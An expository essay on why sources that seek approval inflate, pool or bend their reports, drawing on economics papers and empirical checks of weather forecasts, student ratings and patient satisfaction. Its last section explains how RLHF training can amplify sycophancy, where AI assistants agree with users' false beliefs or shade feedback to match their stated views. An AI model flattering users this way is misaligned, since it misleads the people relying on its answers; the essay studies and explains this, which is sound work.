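Approval often depends on whether a number is high enough. Lovén and Tarkoma analyse this case, where "approval" means permission to act. In their main example, an AI agent states its confidence that an action will succeed, and an overseer decides whether to let it proceed without human review. The agent is rewarded both for stating its confidence accurately and for getting permission.

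In the paper's worked example, the overseer wants to permit actions with more than a 40% chance of success. Permission is worth 0.09 on the scale of the Brier penalty. If the overseer naively sets the threshold at 40%, any agent with a chance between 10% and 40% will report 40%, because exaggerating adds at most (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 to its expected penalty, which is no more than permission is worth.

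The overseer can solve this by setting the bar for permission at 70%. An agent whose true chance p is below 70% loses (0.7 − p)² in expected score by reporting 70%. Permission is worth 0.09 to the agent, and (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, so exaggerating is worthwhile only if p is at least 40%. Agents below 40% therefore tell the truth and don't get permission. Those between 40% and 70% all report 70%, and those above 70% tell the truth. The overseer permits exactly the actions she would have permitted if she had known every agent's true chance.

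This table compares the three kinds of reward. The first column of reports assumes that the audience likes 90% best, and the second assumes a steady benefit with k = 0.3.

| Belief | Report with approval alone | Report with a steady benefit | Report with a bar at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| 30% | 90% | 45% | 30% |
| 50% | 90% | 65% | 70% |
| 60% | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% | 85% | 70% |
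| 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The bar preserves the overseer's yes-or-no decision but erases the differences among probabilities between 40% and 70%, which matters to anyone who uses the number for something else. Suppose submitting a draft costs a second person $60,000 and winning pays $100,000, so she breaks even at a 60% chance. Suppose also that the beliefs behind the reports of 70% are evenly spread between 40% and 70%, so they average 55%. If she takes "70%" at face value, she will submit all these drafts and lose an average of $5,000 on each. If she recalibrates, she will read "70%" as 55% and shelve them all. That avoids the loss, but it gives up the third of the drafts that have a 60% to 70% chance, which would have earned an average of $5,000 each.

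Lovén and Tarkoma give examples of such second users, including a clinician who reads a triage score and an insurer who uses a stated risk to set a premium. They also point out that averaging many sources doesn't help if they all exaggerate in the same direction.

Granting permission by lottery, with a better chance for higher reports, can't prevent the bunching if the overseer must still permit every agent above 40% and none below. At a report of r, the chance of permission can't exceed (r − 0.4)² / 0.09, or agents just below 40% would exaggerate to get it. That limit doesn't reach 100% until the report reaches 70%. Agents just above 40% must be certain of permission, so under any such rule they have to raise their reports to 70%.

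If permission is worth more than 0.36, even a bar at 100% is too low, because an agent with a 40% chance loses only (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 by claiming certainty. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest granting permission to only some of those who report 100%. If permission is worth 0.48, for example, a three-in-four chance of it is worth 0.36, which puts the dividing line back at 40%. But a quarter of the actions above the line then don't go ahead.

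### From permission to being liked

The results about how reports change also apply to a reviewer who wants to be liked. Her reward combines a penalty for error with a benefit that depends on her report, and the algebra is the same whether that benefit is permission, a repeat contract or being liked. If applicants like her gradually more as her numbers rise, she inflates them. If they rehire her only when her number is above some level, her reports bunch at that level because she raises those that would have fallen just short.

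The result that the decision still comes out right doesn't carry over so easily. The overseer chooses the bar and announces it in advance, but nobody sets the point at which applicants become pleased. Suppose applicants rehire any reviewer who says at least 50%, and being rehired is worth 0.09 to her. She will then say 50% for every draft she puts between 20% and 50%. An applicant whose break-even point is 30% would like to shelve the drafts between 20% and 30%, but can't tell which they are. If the reviewer's beliefs about the drafts in this group are evenly spread, they average 35%, so the applicant will submit all of them.

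Even a deliberately chosen bar works only if the person who sets it knows how much the source values approval. If the benefit in the worked case were 0.16 instead of 0.09, everyone whose true estimate is between 30% and 70% would report 70%, and the overseer would permit actions that she should block.

### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier's remedy is to pay the expert a proper score minus whatever he gains from the decision. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50% or more, and the kickback is worth 0.04 to him on the Brier scale. Without a correction, he will say 50% whenever he believes the chance is between 30% and 50%. If the mayor deducts 0.04 from his pay whenever she rents the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback, and he does best by reporting the chance he believes. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes an expert with a stake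 in the decision honest is a proper score minus the expert's gain from the decision taken.

The deduction can make the forecaster refuse the job. If he expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, he does better by saying nothing and keeping the kickback, so the mayor may have to raise his basic pay. Boutilier concludes that decision makers should look for experts whose interests are close to their own, or whose stake is small compared with what the decision is worth.

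The mayor also has to know the stake. If her estimate is off by 0.01, the forecaster may still shift his forecast, but by at most 10 percentage points, since 0.1² = 0.01. He will do this only when his belief is near 50%. There the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall, so a wrong choice does her little harm. Keeping the bar secret would also reduce, but not remove, his incentive to misreport.

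A mayor who finds out about a kickback can deduct it, but it's hard to imagine an applicant deducting the pleasure of being liked from a reviewer's fee. Lovén and Tarkoma therefore assume that the overseer can't make such a deduction. An institute can sometimes keep reviews from affecting rehiring by leaving that decision to someone who never sees them. The benefit is then the same for every report, so the proper score works again.

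### When talk is free

Many sources are never scored. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify before acting. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which an informed sender and an uninformed receiver want somewhat different actions and each understands the other's incentives.

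Suppose the applicant decides how much work to put into a draft, on a scale from 0 to 100. Her ideal amount equals the draft's percentage chance of winning, and every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The reviewer also sells editing services, so his ideal amount is 10 points higher. Each of them loses the square of the difference between the actual amount and their ideal.

If the applicant took the source's numbers literally, he would add 10 to each. She would learn to subtract 10, so he would add 20, and so on. He faces no penalty for exaggerating that would stop this escalation, so no rule for recovering his exact estimates from his numbers can last.

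A coarse code can. Suppose he says only "weak" or "strong", with the dividing line at c. A draft called "weak" then has an average chance of c/2, and one called "strong" has an average of (c + 100)/2, so the applicant works those amounts. For the line to hold, a reviewer whose draft is exactly at c must be indifferent between the two words. His ideal amount, c + 10, must therefore lie halfway between the two amounts of work:

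c + 10 = (2c + 100) / 4

The solution is c = 30. The reviewer says "weak" below 30% and "strong" above it, and the applicant responds with 15 units of work to "weak" and 65 to "strong". A reviewer with a 25% draft would like the applicant to do 35 units. That is closer to 15 than to 65, so he has no reason to lie.

The same reasoning shows that the reviewer can credibly use fewer grades as interests diverge. If he wants only 1 extra unit of work, he can use up to seven grades, and if he wants 5 extra, he can use up to three. If he wants 25 or more, he can't credibly say anything. Sobel and Crawford prove that, in general, the sender reveals only which interval the truth lies in, and that the receiver does better as their preferences become more similar, if they use the most informative code available.

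In this example the applicant never believes anything false. She already reads "strong" as 65%, so she would learn nothing from a record of past cases, and she cannot recover the distinctions within each group. But the two words still remove 63% of the average squared error she would make without a reviewer, so even a source that pools most of what it knows can be useful.

Advisers can distort their advice even when they agree with their clients about nearly everything. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an agent who recommends one of several projects to a principal who may reject them all. The agent shares her preferences among the projects but doesn't care what she would gain by rejecting them. If that gain is moderate, he favours projects that will look good to her when he recommends them, even if another project would be better for them both. He needs her approval,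 so his advice depends partly on what she already finds plausible.

### Agreeing with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) gives another reason why the audience's existing opinion matters. A firm wants an employee to investigate something carefully but can't observe the truth, so it can pay her more when her report is close to her supervisor's own impression. This works well if she doesn't know what the supervisor thinks. Both of them have looked at the same facts, so her best guess at his impression is her own finding, and investigating more carefully brings that finding closer to his impression.

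She has a reason to misreport her findings when she can guess her supervisor's opinion from something other than her investigation. Suppose her investigation suggests that a project has a 70% chance of success, but she has heard that he puts it at about 40%. To match him, she should report a number between the two. If she gives both pieces of information equal weight, she will say 55%. If she is certain of his opinion, she will say 40%, and her investigation will have no effect on her report.

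This distortion is harder to correct than a steady upward shift. A report of 55% might come from a finding of 70% and a rumour of 40%, or from a finding of 40% and a rumour of 70%. Someone who doesn't know which rumours she has heard can't recover the finding. The supervisor is also likely to overrate her report, because it seems to confirm his view but partly repeats it.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep employees honest, even though they will then work less hard. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz show that firms don't have to choose, because what they call integrity contracts can make the employee both work hard and report truthfully. If they are right, the problem is simple payment for agreement, and subjective evaluation doesn't have to produce yes men. Few workplaces have contracts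 designed this carefully, though, so Prendergast's model may still describe many of them.

### Looking well informed

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that the problem remains even if the audience waits for the outcome and approves only of sources that turn out to be well informed. The expert in the paper has no interest in the decision and only wants people to think that her information is good. An evaluator sees her message, later learns the outcome, and then judges her ability.

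Their simplest example has two outcomes and two possible hunches. Suppose a reviewer has a hunch about whether each draft will win or lose. Such hunches are right 70% of the time on average, and better reviewers' hunches are right more often, but neither she nor the evaluator knows how good she is. She can say only "win" or "lose".

Suppose 80% of drafts win. When her hunch is that a draft will lose, the chance that it will win is still:

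(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

She is more likely to look competent if she says "win", so she says it whatever her hunch. An evaluator who understands this will ignore her forecast. If the base rate is 60% instead, a negative hunch lowers the chance of winning to 39%, so she is more likely to look competent if she reports the hunch honestly. With hunches of this quality, she has this incentive to be honest only if the base rate is between 30% and 70%.

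A Brier score would have preserved her information at a base rate of 80%, because a proper score rewards an honest probability. She would have said 90% after a positive hunch and 63% after a negative one, which an applicant with a break-even point of 70% could have used. An audience that tries to infer ability from "right" and "wrong" rewards the safest guess instead, even though it sees the same outcomes.

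When hunches come in more than two strengths, as they usually do, complete honesty fails in almost every version of the model. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, experts shift their reports towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme prediction looks as if it came from bad information. In an earlier version, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages, however finely graded the expert's information is, so she can credibly say which way her evidence points but not how strongly.

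The desire for approval can therefore make a reviewer too gloomy, rather than flattering, in a field where most applications fail. The bias can also reverse if experts know how good they are. Able experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so if an evaluator takes stated beliefs at face value, every expert has a reason to exaggerate in order to seem able.

These results assume that the evaluator updates by Bayes' rule, which real audiences may not do. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the idea in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, but participants also behaved in ways that standard theory doesn't predict.

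### Approval before and after the outcome

Approval given after the outcome is known is imperfect, but it can be far better than approval given before. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro made this point about news media in 2006. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that in their model, a media firm that wants a reputation for accuracy is reluctant to report evidence that conflicts with its customers' beliefs, even when it thinks the evidence is true. The firm is reluctant because customers judge a report's quality partly by how plausible it seems, even if they don't enjoy hearing that they are right.

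An invented example shows how this works. Suppose half of all newspapers are excellent and always right, while the other half guess at random. A reader is 80% sure that a distant war is going well, and she assumes that papers print what they believe. By her lights, an excellent paper has a 20% chance of reporting that the war is going badly, and a guessing paper has a 50% chance. So when her paper reports bad news, the chance that it is excellent falls from 50% to:

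0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 29%

If the newspaper had reported good news, the chance would have risen to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 62%. Her reasoning is sound given what she believes, but it gives the paper a reason to tell her what she expects.

Now suppose she finds out how the war was really going before she renews her subscription. If it was going badly, a paper that said so has a 67% chance of being excellent, and a paper that said it was going well has no chance. If it was going well, the reverse is true. Her earlier opinion about the war no longer affects her judgement of the paper, so the paper does best by printing whatever its editors think is more likely.

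A source that wants approval may still report honestly if its reader only sometimes learns the truth. Suppose a newspaper is 90% sure the war is going badly and wants the reader to think as well of it as possible. If she never learns the truth, reporting bad news leaves its reputation at 29% instead of 62%, a loss of 33 points. If she does, reporting bad news gains it an average of 53 points, because it gets the 67% nine times out of ten instead of one time out of ten. The newspaper should therefore report the bad news if the chance that she learns the truth in time is above 38%. A newspaper that was less sure of its evidence would need a higher chance.

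The model predicts more bias in stories whose outcomes take a long time to become known. Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006) gives foreign wars as an example, and weather forecasts and sports scores as examples of stories with less bias. It points out that almost nobody accuses the New York Times or Fox News of slanting the weather. Competition between outlets can also reduce bias, because a paper that distorts a story risks exposure by a rival.

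It therefore matters when the institute renews reviewers' contracts. Cleo will do well if applicants vote on the day the reviews arrive, but if they vote after the funder's decision, with the reviews in front of them, the 60 failures to which she gave a 90% chance of success will count against her. The delay helps only if applicants compare the outcome with what each reviewer said. If they are pleased with every reviewer when they win and annoyed with every reviewer when they lose, reviewers have no reason to change their predictions.

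## Can an approval-seeking source be checked against the world?

Cleo wants only to be liked, but anyone who has the trial year's table can see that she gave a 90% chance to 60 drafts that lost. So the third claim of the thesis, that nobody can check an approval-optimised source against the world, can't be true in every sense. Someone who makes it could mean any of three things:

- A source that learns only from approval can't find out that it is wrong.
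- A source that wants approval drifts towards statements with no outcome attached, such as "promising" or "great work".
- No outsider can score such a source.

### Learning from applause alone

Suppose Cleo never hears which drafts won. All she sees is whether each applicant liked her review, and applicants like 80% of her reviews whether the draft goes on to win or lose. In symbols:

P(approval | signal, outcome) = P(approval | signal)

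Suppose 40% of the drafts she rates at 90% win in one year, and 90% of them win in another, when the funder is generous. Her ratings are badly wrong in the first year and exactly right in the second, but she gets about 80 favourable reactions out of 100 in both. Any method of learning from those reactions has the same data in both years and must reach the same conclusion. She can't correct her ratings because nothing she sees depends on whether they were right.

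The argument is sound, but it needs two premises. Approval has to be the source's only evidence, and it has to be independent of the outcome once we know what the source said. The second premise often fails slightly, because applicants may react after the funder's decision or may already know something about their drafts' chances.

If applicants like 80% of the reviews of drafts that win and 60% of the reviews of drafts that lose, Cleo's approval rate will be 68% in the bad year and 78% in the good one. By the earlier formula for sample sizes, she would need about 70 reactions to tell these rates apart, while a handful of actual results would be enough to tell the years apart. She would also have to know the 80% and 60% in advance. Otherwise she might attribute the lower rate to applicants who are harder to please. Approval that depends weakly on accuracy therefore allows correction in principle,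 but makes it slow and uncertain.

Others can still find Cleo's mistakes. The institute has her ratings and the funder's decisions, so it can compare them in an afternoon and find errors she could never learn about from applause.

### Drifting into vagueness

The worry about vague praise is a prediction that a source will become vaguer once it depends on approval. It assumes that a source loses approval when its precise statements turn out wrong, that audiences don't mind vagueness, and that the source notices this and adapts. Each assumption may hold for some audiences and not others. An applicant about to spend $30,000 might well drop a reviewer who won't give her a number. To show that sources do become vaguer, someone would have to count how many of a source's statements are checkable before and after it comes to depend on approval, or compare similar sources that depend on it to different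 degrees.

People can check vague statements too, as the musician did with Carol's "nice" and "lovely". Suppose a reviewer called Jon never gives numbers. He writes "great work" on 60 of 100 drafts, of which 30 win, and "promising" on the other 40, of which 10 win. A draft he calls "great work" therefore has a 50% chance of winning, and one he calls "promising" has a 25% chance. An applicant who knows this can submit only the "great work" drafts and average $12,000 per draft, compared with $10,000 if she submits everything. Meteorologists check worded forecasts in a similar way. The online guide *Forecast verification* includes worded outlooks among the forecasts that can be verified, by sorting them into yes or no or into several categories.

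Jon could object that "great work" referred to the prose, not the draft's chances of winning. That would be a fair defence against the charge of being wrong, but it doesn't affect the applicant's calculation, because she wants to know how useful his words are for her decision.

If he wrote "promising" on everything, his reviews would be useless because of pooling, not vagueness.

### Scoring from outside

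Scoring a source requires records of what it said and what happened, and a way to match them case by case. The source's motive isn't part of the calculation, so Cleo's Brier score is 0.49 whether she is a flatterer or an optimist. An outsider can therefore score an approval-optimised source whenever its signals are explicit and someone records the outcomes.

Checking a source requires a record of its feedback and a record of the outcome, and often one of them is missing. Praise in a private conversation goes unrecorded, some outcomes take decades, and applicants may never submit the drafts that got low ratings, so no one sees how those drafts would have done. These obstacles affect honest sources too. A source that wants to be liked may add to them by refusing to put its judgments in writing, though its users can notice this refusal.

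Outsiders have checked several sources that either depend on pleasing people or measure how pleased people are. The results varied more than we would expect if these sources simply flattered people.

### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

The Weather Channel is a commercial broadcaster, so it depends on its audience in a way that a government weather service doesn't. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 169,163 of its rain probabilities for 42 places across the United States. The forecasts covered the daytime hours, from the same day to nine days ahead, over 14 months from November 2004. The company's website didn't archive them, so the researchers recorded them once a day and compared them with hourly readings from nearby weather stations.

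| Days ahead | Average forecast | Share of periods with rain | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same day) | 23.2% | 18.0% | 36% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% | 32% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 16% |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 5% |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | −12% |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | −8% |

"Skill" is the skill score from earlier, with the base rate as the reference. At short range the forecasts were clearly informative. Same-day probabilities from 40% to 90% were also well calibrated, but the low ones weren't. The company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those days. Someone who cancels a picnic whenever the chance of rain is above 10% would have cancelled on all of them, when she should have gone ahead because the actual rate was below her limit.

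This is inflation, and a user with the record could have corrected it by reading "20%" as about 5%. Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with one of the company's meteorologists, suggest that it came from the way forecasts were edited rather than from audience pressure, although people who get soaked without warning probably do complain more than people who carry an umbrella for nothing. Instead of editing the probabilities directly, the forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all the "dry" probabilities as nearly the same. If so, the forecasts were pooled to some extent as well as inflated.

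We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The same-day bias was much larger in the warm half of the year (8.6 percentage points) than in the cool half (2.9), which is what we'd expect if forecasters were protecting people's outdoor plans. But edits like "isolated thunder" are presumably also more common in summer. Forecasts can evidently be too high without anyone trying to please. People rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, but the eight-day forecasts were still 5.2 points too high on average, as much as the same-day ones.

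Part of the same-day gap may come from the study's method. Bickel and Kim collected each forecast in the late morning, Central time, and didn't count rain that had already fallen. If the company's figure still described the whole day, it would look too high. But next-day forecasts don't have this problem, and their low probabilities were miscalibrated too. The company also defined its daytime figure as the highest of its hourly chances, which should, if anything, have made it too low for the whole period.

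The long-range forecasts count against the idea that sources with an audience become vague. In 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, the company gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. These numbers were precise, but the company couldn't predict rain that far ahead, and its users would have done better with the base rate. In the larger record described earlier, Bickel and colleagues again found no skill or negative skill in The Weather Channel's forecasts for seven to nine days ahead. At shorter range, its forecasts had some skill but less than the National Weather Service's.

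Brooks, Witt and Eilts made this kind of check a decade earlier. For *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (1997), they collected about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City from the Weather Service and the main local media, and concluded that none was clearly the best.

### Student evaluations and later courses

Universities often use students' ratings of professors in promotion decisions, so professors have a reason to seek approval. The ratings are supposed to show how well someone teaches, but this is usually difficult to check because students choose their professors, and a professor who attracts strong students will look like a good teacher.

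Carrell and West avoided this problem in *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010) by using records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy from 2000 to 2007. The registrar there assigns students to sections of the core courses at random. Everyone taking introductory calculus had the same syllabus and exams, and each professor marked one exam question for all the students, so a lenient professor couldn't raise only his own students' scores. Students also had to take later courses that built on calculus, even if they disliked calculus.

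The economists estimated each professor's *value added* in the calculus course and in the later courses, meaning how much better his students did than their backgrounds and entrance scores would predict. Students' ratings had a rank correlation of +0.36 with value added in calculus and −0.31 with value added in the later courses. (A rank correlation is +1 if two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.) The pattern was the same for all six survey questions in the published table, including how much students thought they had learned. One professor ranked last for later learning but sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results.

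The evidence that students punish good teaching is weaker than these figures suggest. Professors' rankings on the two kinds of value added have a correlation of −0.68, but the statistical model behind the rankings implies a correlation of only about −0.15 between the professors' true effects, with a margin of error that includes zero.

The estimation method probably explains much of the difference. A class that happens to be strong does well both in calculus and later, and the model rightly attributes this shared success to the class and not the professor. His two estimates then depend largely on the difference between the two results, which pushes one estimate up as it pushes the other down. Even if students' ratings followed only calculus results, the −0.68 by itself would give them a correlation of about −0.68 × 0.36 = −0.24 with the later estimates, which is most of the −0.31.

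Carrell and West report a safer conclusion in an earlier version of the paper. Across all subjects, ratings predict achievement in the current course but are "poor predictors" of achievement in later ones. The professor's effect on any one student is also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised scores by about 5% of a standard deviation, both in calculus and in later courses.

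It also isn't clear why calculus results and later results would diverge. Less experienced professors got better results in calculus and worse ones later, so they may have taught more closely to the exam, which all the professors saw in advance. Carrell and West also mention the possibility that students who did badly in calculus worked harder afterwards to make up for it, in which case a professor could score well on later learning by teaching badly.

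The ratings measured how the current course was going. They differed from one professor to another, and the differences were correlated with exam results. There is no sign that the problem was inflation, which wouldn't have changed the professors' order. A department can get some information about exam results from the ratings, but if it wants to know whether students will cope with aeronautics two years later, it should look at how they do in aeronautics.

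### Patient satisfaction and mortality

An alarming result about approval comes from a medical study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). It used a national survey in which American adults said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers divided people into four groups by satisfaction and followed 36,428 of them for an average of 3.9 years, during which 1,396 died.

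The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%), after adjustment for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of health care. In the following year they were also more likely to go into hospital and spent about 9% more on health care, though they seemed slightly less likely to visit an emergency department.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors who want to please patients may give them tests and treatments they ask for but don't need, and that some of these do harm. That would make approval dangerous as well as uninformative. But the study was observational, so other differences between satisfied and dissatisfied patients could explain the excess deaths. Very ill people, for instance, may depend more on their doctors and be more grateful to them. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis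 without people who rated their health as poor and had three or more chronic diseases. The excess risk rose to 44%, which counts against the simplest version of the objection but doesn't rule out an effect of illness that the survey missed.

The risk also didn't rise step by step across the groups, though we might expect it to if satisfaction reflected harmful care. The two middle groups had risks only 8% and 2% above that of the least satisfied group, and either difference could easily be chance.

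Critics responded quickly. In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) gave several methodological reasons why the result might be spurious. In lecture slides, Hays, a specialist in patient surveys, pointed out that only 21% of the deaths were of a kind that medical care could have prevented, and that more than half came over two years after the survey. A patient's opinion of her doctor in one year may be a poor guide to her care three years later.

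Xu, Buta and colleagues then reanalysed the same survey data and found that the link with satisfaction held for deaths that medical care couldn't have prevented but not for those it could. We'd expect this if a hidden difference between the patients, such as how ill they were, explained the result. The finding isn't conclusive, because a death from an unnecessary treatment might not be counted as preventable, but it makes the alarming interpretation much less likely. The original team later conceded, in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019), that their first study had included few deaths and had wide margins of error.

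The proposed mechanism has also found little support. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* compared groups of patients whose doctors provided more or less care of little benefit. Patients who got more of it didn't give meaningfully better ratings. The one notable difference was that they reported more appointments running late, so wasteful care may be a sign of a badly run practice rather than an indulgent doctor. This study was also correlational.

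Most other research suggests that satisfied patients do better. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, a review by Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), reports that better experiences of care are associated with better clinical outcomes, safer hospitals and less use of health care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes another review, of 55 studies, in which 77% of the results showed a positive association, 22% showed none and under 1% showed a negative one. (These percentages presumably count individual comparisons, since one study out of 55 would be nearly 2%.) Counting results gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one, and most of this work has the same problem of cause and effect as Fenton's. Patients may be happier with their doctors because they recovered well.

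Results for particular diseases are mixed. *Racial and ethnic disparities in self-reported general and mental health status* cites a study of lung cancer in which better experiences with specialists were associated with lower mortality among White, Hispanic and Asian patients. *Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality* found a link between healthcare experiences and mortality only in some racial groups.

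Outsiders checked patient satisfaction against survival but couldn't agree on what the comparison meant. It would be unfair to accuse the patients of inflating or pooling their answers, because the questions were mostly about listening, explaining, respect and time, which patients are well placed to judge. Reading the answers as a forecast of survival uses them for something the questions weren't designed to measure.

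### How to check a source

These cases suggest that checking a source that may be trying to please starts with getting a dated, explicit statement before anyone knows the outcome. An applicant can ask "What is the chance that this wins funding in the spring round?", which calls for a number, instead of "What do you think of my draft?", which invites a compliment. If the source will only give words, she should write down the exact words and the date. She shouldn't count on the source to keep the record, just as Bickel and Kim couldn't count on The Weather Channel's website to do so.

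She should also decide in advance what will count as the outcome. Bickel and Kim counted anything under a hundredth of an inch as no rain, so there was no arguing afterwards about whether it had rained. The other two studies show how much the choice of outcome matters. The calculus professor who ranked seventh on one measure ranked last on another. Someone who chose the outcome after seeing Fenton's data could report either that satisfied patients have fewer emergencies or that they are more likely to die. An applicant who hasn't decided whether she cares about winning the grant or doing good research can likewise find an outcome that supports almost any reviewer.

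Next, she should compare what the source said about cases that turned out well with what it said about cases that turned out badly. Jon could truthfully advertise that he had called 30 of the 40 winning drafts "great work" (75%), but he also said it of 30 of the 60 losing drafts (50%). His praise is informative only if these two rates differ, and a list of successes gives only the first. Here the gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so it probably isn't luck.

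She can also use the comparison to identify the problem. If good and bad cases got the same signals, the source is pooling them or can't tell them apart, and she should find another source. If good cases got higher signals but all the signals are too high, the source is inflating them, and she can recalibrate. If the signals correlate with an outcome other than the one she chose, as students' ratings do, she can keep the source for that outcome and find another for hers.

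Someone without a full record can check more quickly by asking whether the source has ever given an unwelcome answer that proved right. A source loses approval by giving such an answer, so one is better evidence than any number of compliments that came true. Cleo has never given one, but Ana gave 50 drafts a 10% chance of winning, and 45 of them lost.

The count should be compared with the base rate, because most drafts lose anyway. A reviewer who picked 50 drafts at random and called them hopeless would have been right about 30 of them on average. Dev was right about only 15 of the 50 drafts he rated at 10%, so a few well-chosen stories about his brave predictions could make him look far better than his record. Whether a rating is "unwelcome" also depends on how the source usually rates drafts. Eli has never gone below 60%, but a 60% from him is bad news, and 45 of the 50 drafts he rated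 that way lost.

Sometimes a source has no unwelcome answers on record because it has only seen good work. The applicant can then send it a mixture of old drafts that won and lost, without saying which are which. She should use several of each, since a single rejected draft may have been good but unlucky.

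## AI assistants trained on approval and on outcomes

An applicant can also show her draft to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Each assistant runs on a *language model*, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies train these models partly on people's opinions of their answers, so an assistant is literally an approval-optimised source. They also train them on questions whose answers someone can check, which rewards different behaviour.

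### From comparisons to a training target

The standard way to train on opinions is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. First, a base model that can already answer questions writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the one she prefers.

The company then trains a second program, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

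P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A's score should be higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If they prefer A 90% of the time, the gap should be about 2.2.

Finally, the company adjusts the assistant so that its answers get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

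old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly the training favours high scores over staying close to the base model.

None of these steps compares an answer with the world. Accuracy counts only to the extent that raters notice it and prefer it.

### How a mild preference grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used this formula to work out when training makes an assistant more *sycophantic*, by which they mean more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

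Suppose an applicant writes that funders never read budgets, which is false. The base model agrees with her in 40% of its answers and corrects her in 60%. Raters like the agreeing answers slightly better and pick them 60% of the time. Training then has this effect:

| Strength of training (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 77% |

If raters had preferred the corrections by the same margin, training at a strength of 4 would have cut agreement to 12%, because training exaggerates whichever preference the raters have. An assistant that ends up agreeing with nearly everything, true or false, is pooling, so the applicant learns nothing about budgets from its agreement.

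The base model also has to produce both kinds of answer before the training. If it agreed with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to 5%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears when a model gives the same answer whatever the user believes.

Whether training makes a model agree with users more or less can depend on how strong the training is. Weak training favors the type of answer with the higher average score, but strong training can favor a type with a lower average if a few of its answers score exceptionally well. Suppose the base model agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user the other half. Every correction scores 1, while one in ten agreeing answers is charming enough to score 5 and the rest score 0. The agreeing answers average only 0.5, so training at a strength of 0.1 reduces agreement slightly, to 49%.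 At a strength of 1, agreement rises to 85%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are charming ones.

We can't predict the direction by counting raters' choices, either. Suppose that for nine out of ten corrections, raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but the tenth correction is so good that they choose it 99% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons, yet corrections have a higher average score, because a 99% preference implies a much larger gap in scores than a 60% preference.

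Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias toward agreement should be worst when users rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

One study tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement with a user above the truth. It took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a user's challenge to a correct answer. For each one, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The corrections usually had the higher average score, but the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

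In a second test, the researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing earned a higher reward and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern, because a model instructed to agree may not write the answers it would give a real user.

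### Early evidence from raters

The idea that raters were to blame is older. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In a test close to the applicant's situation, the researchers asked for comments on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, sometimes adding "I really like" or "I really dislike" the text. The assistants' comments on the same text were more positive when the user claimed to like it and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Such feedback partly repeats what the user has just said, so she can't learn much from it.

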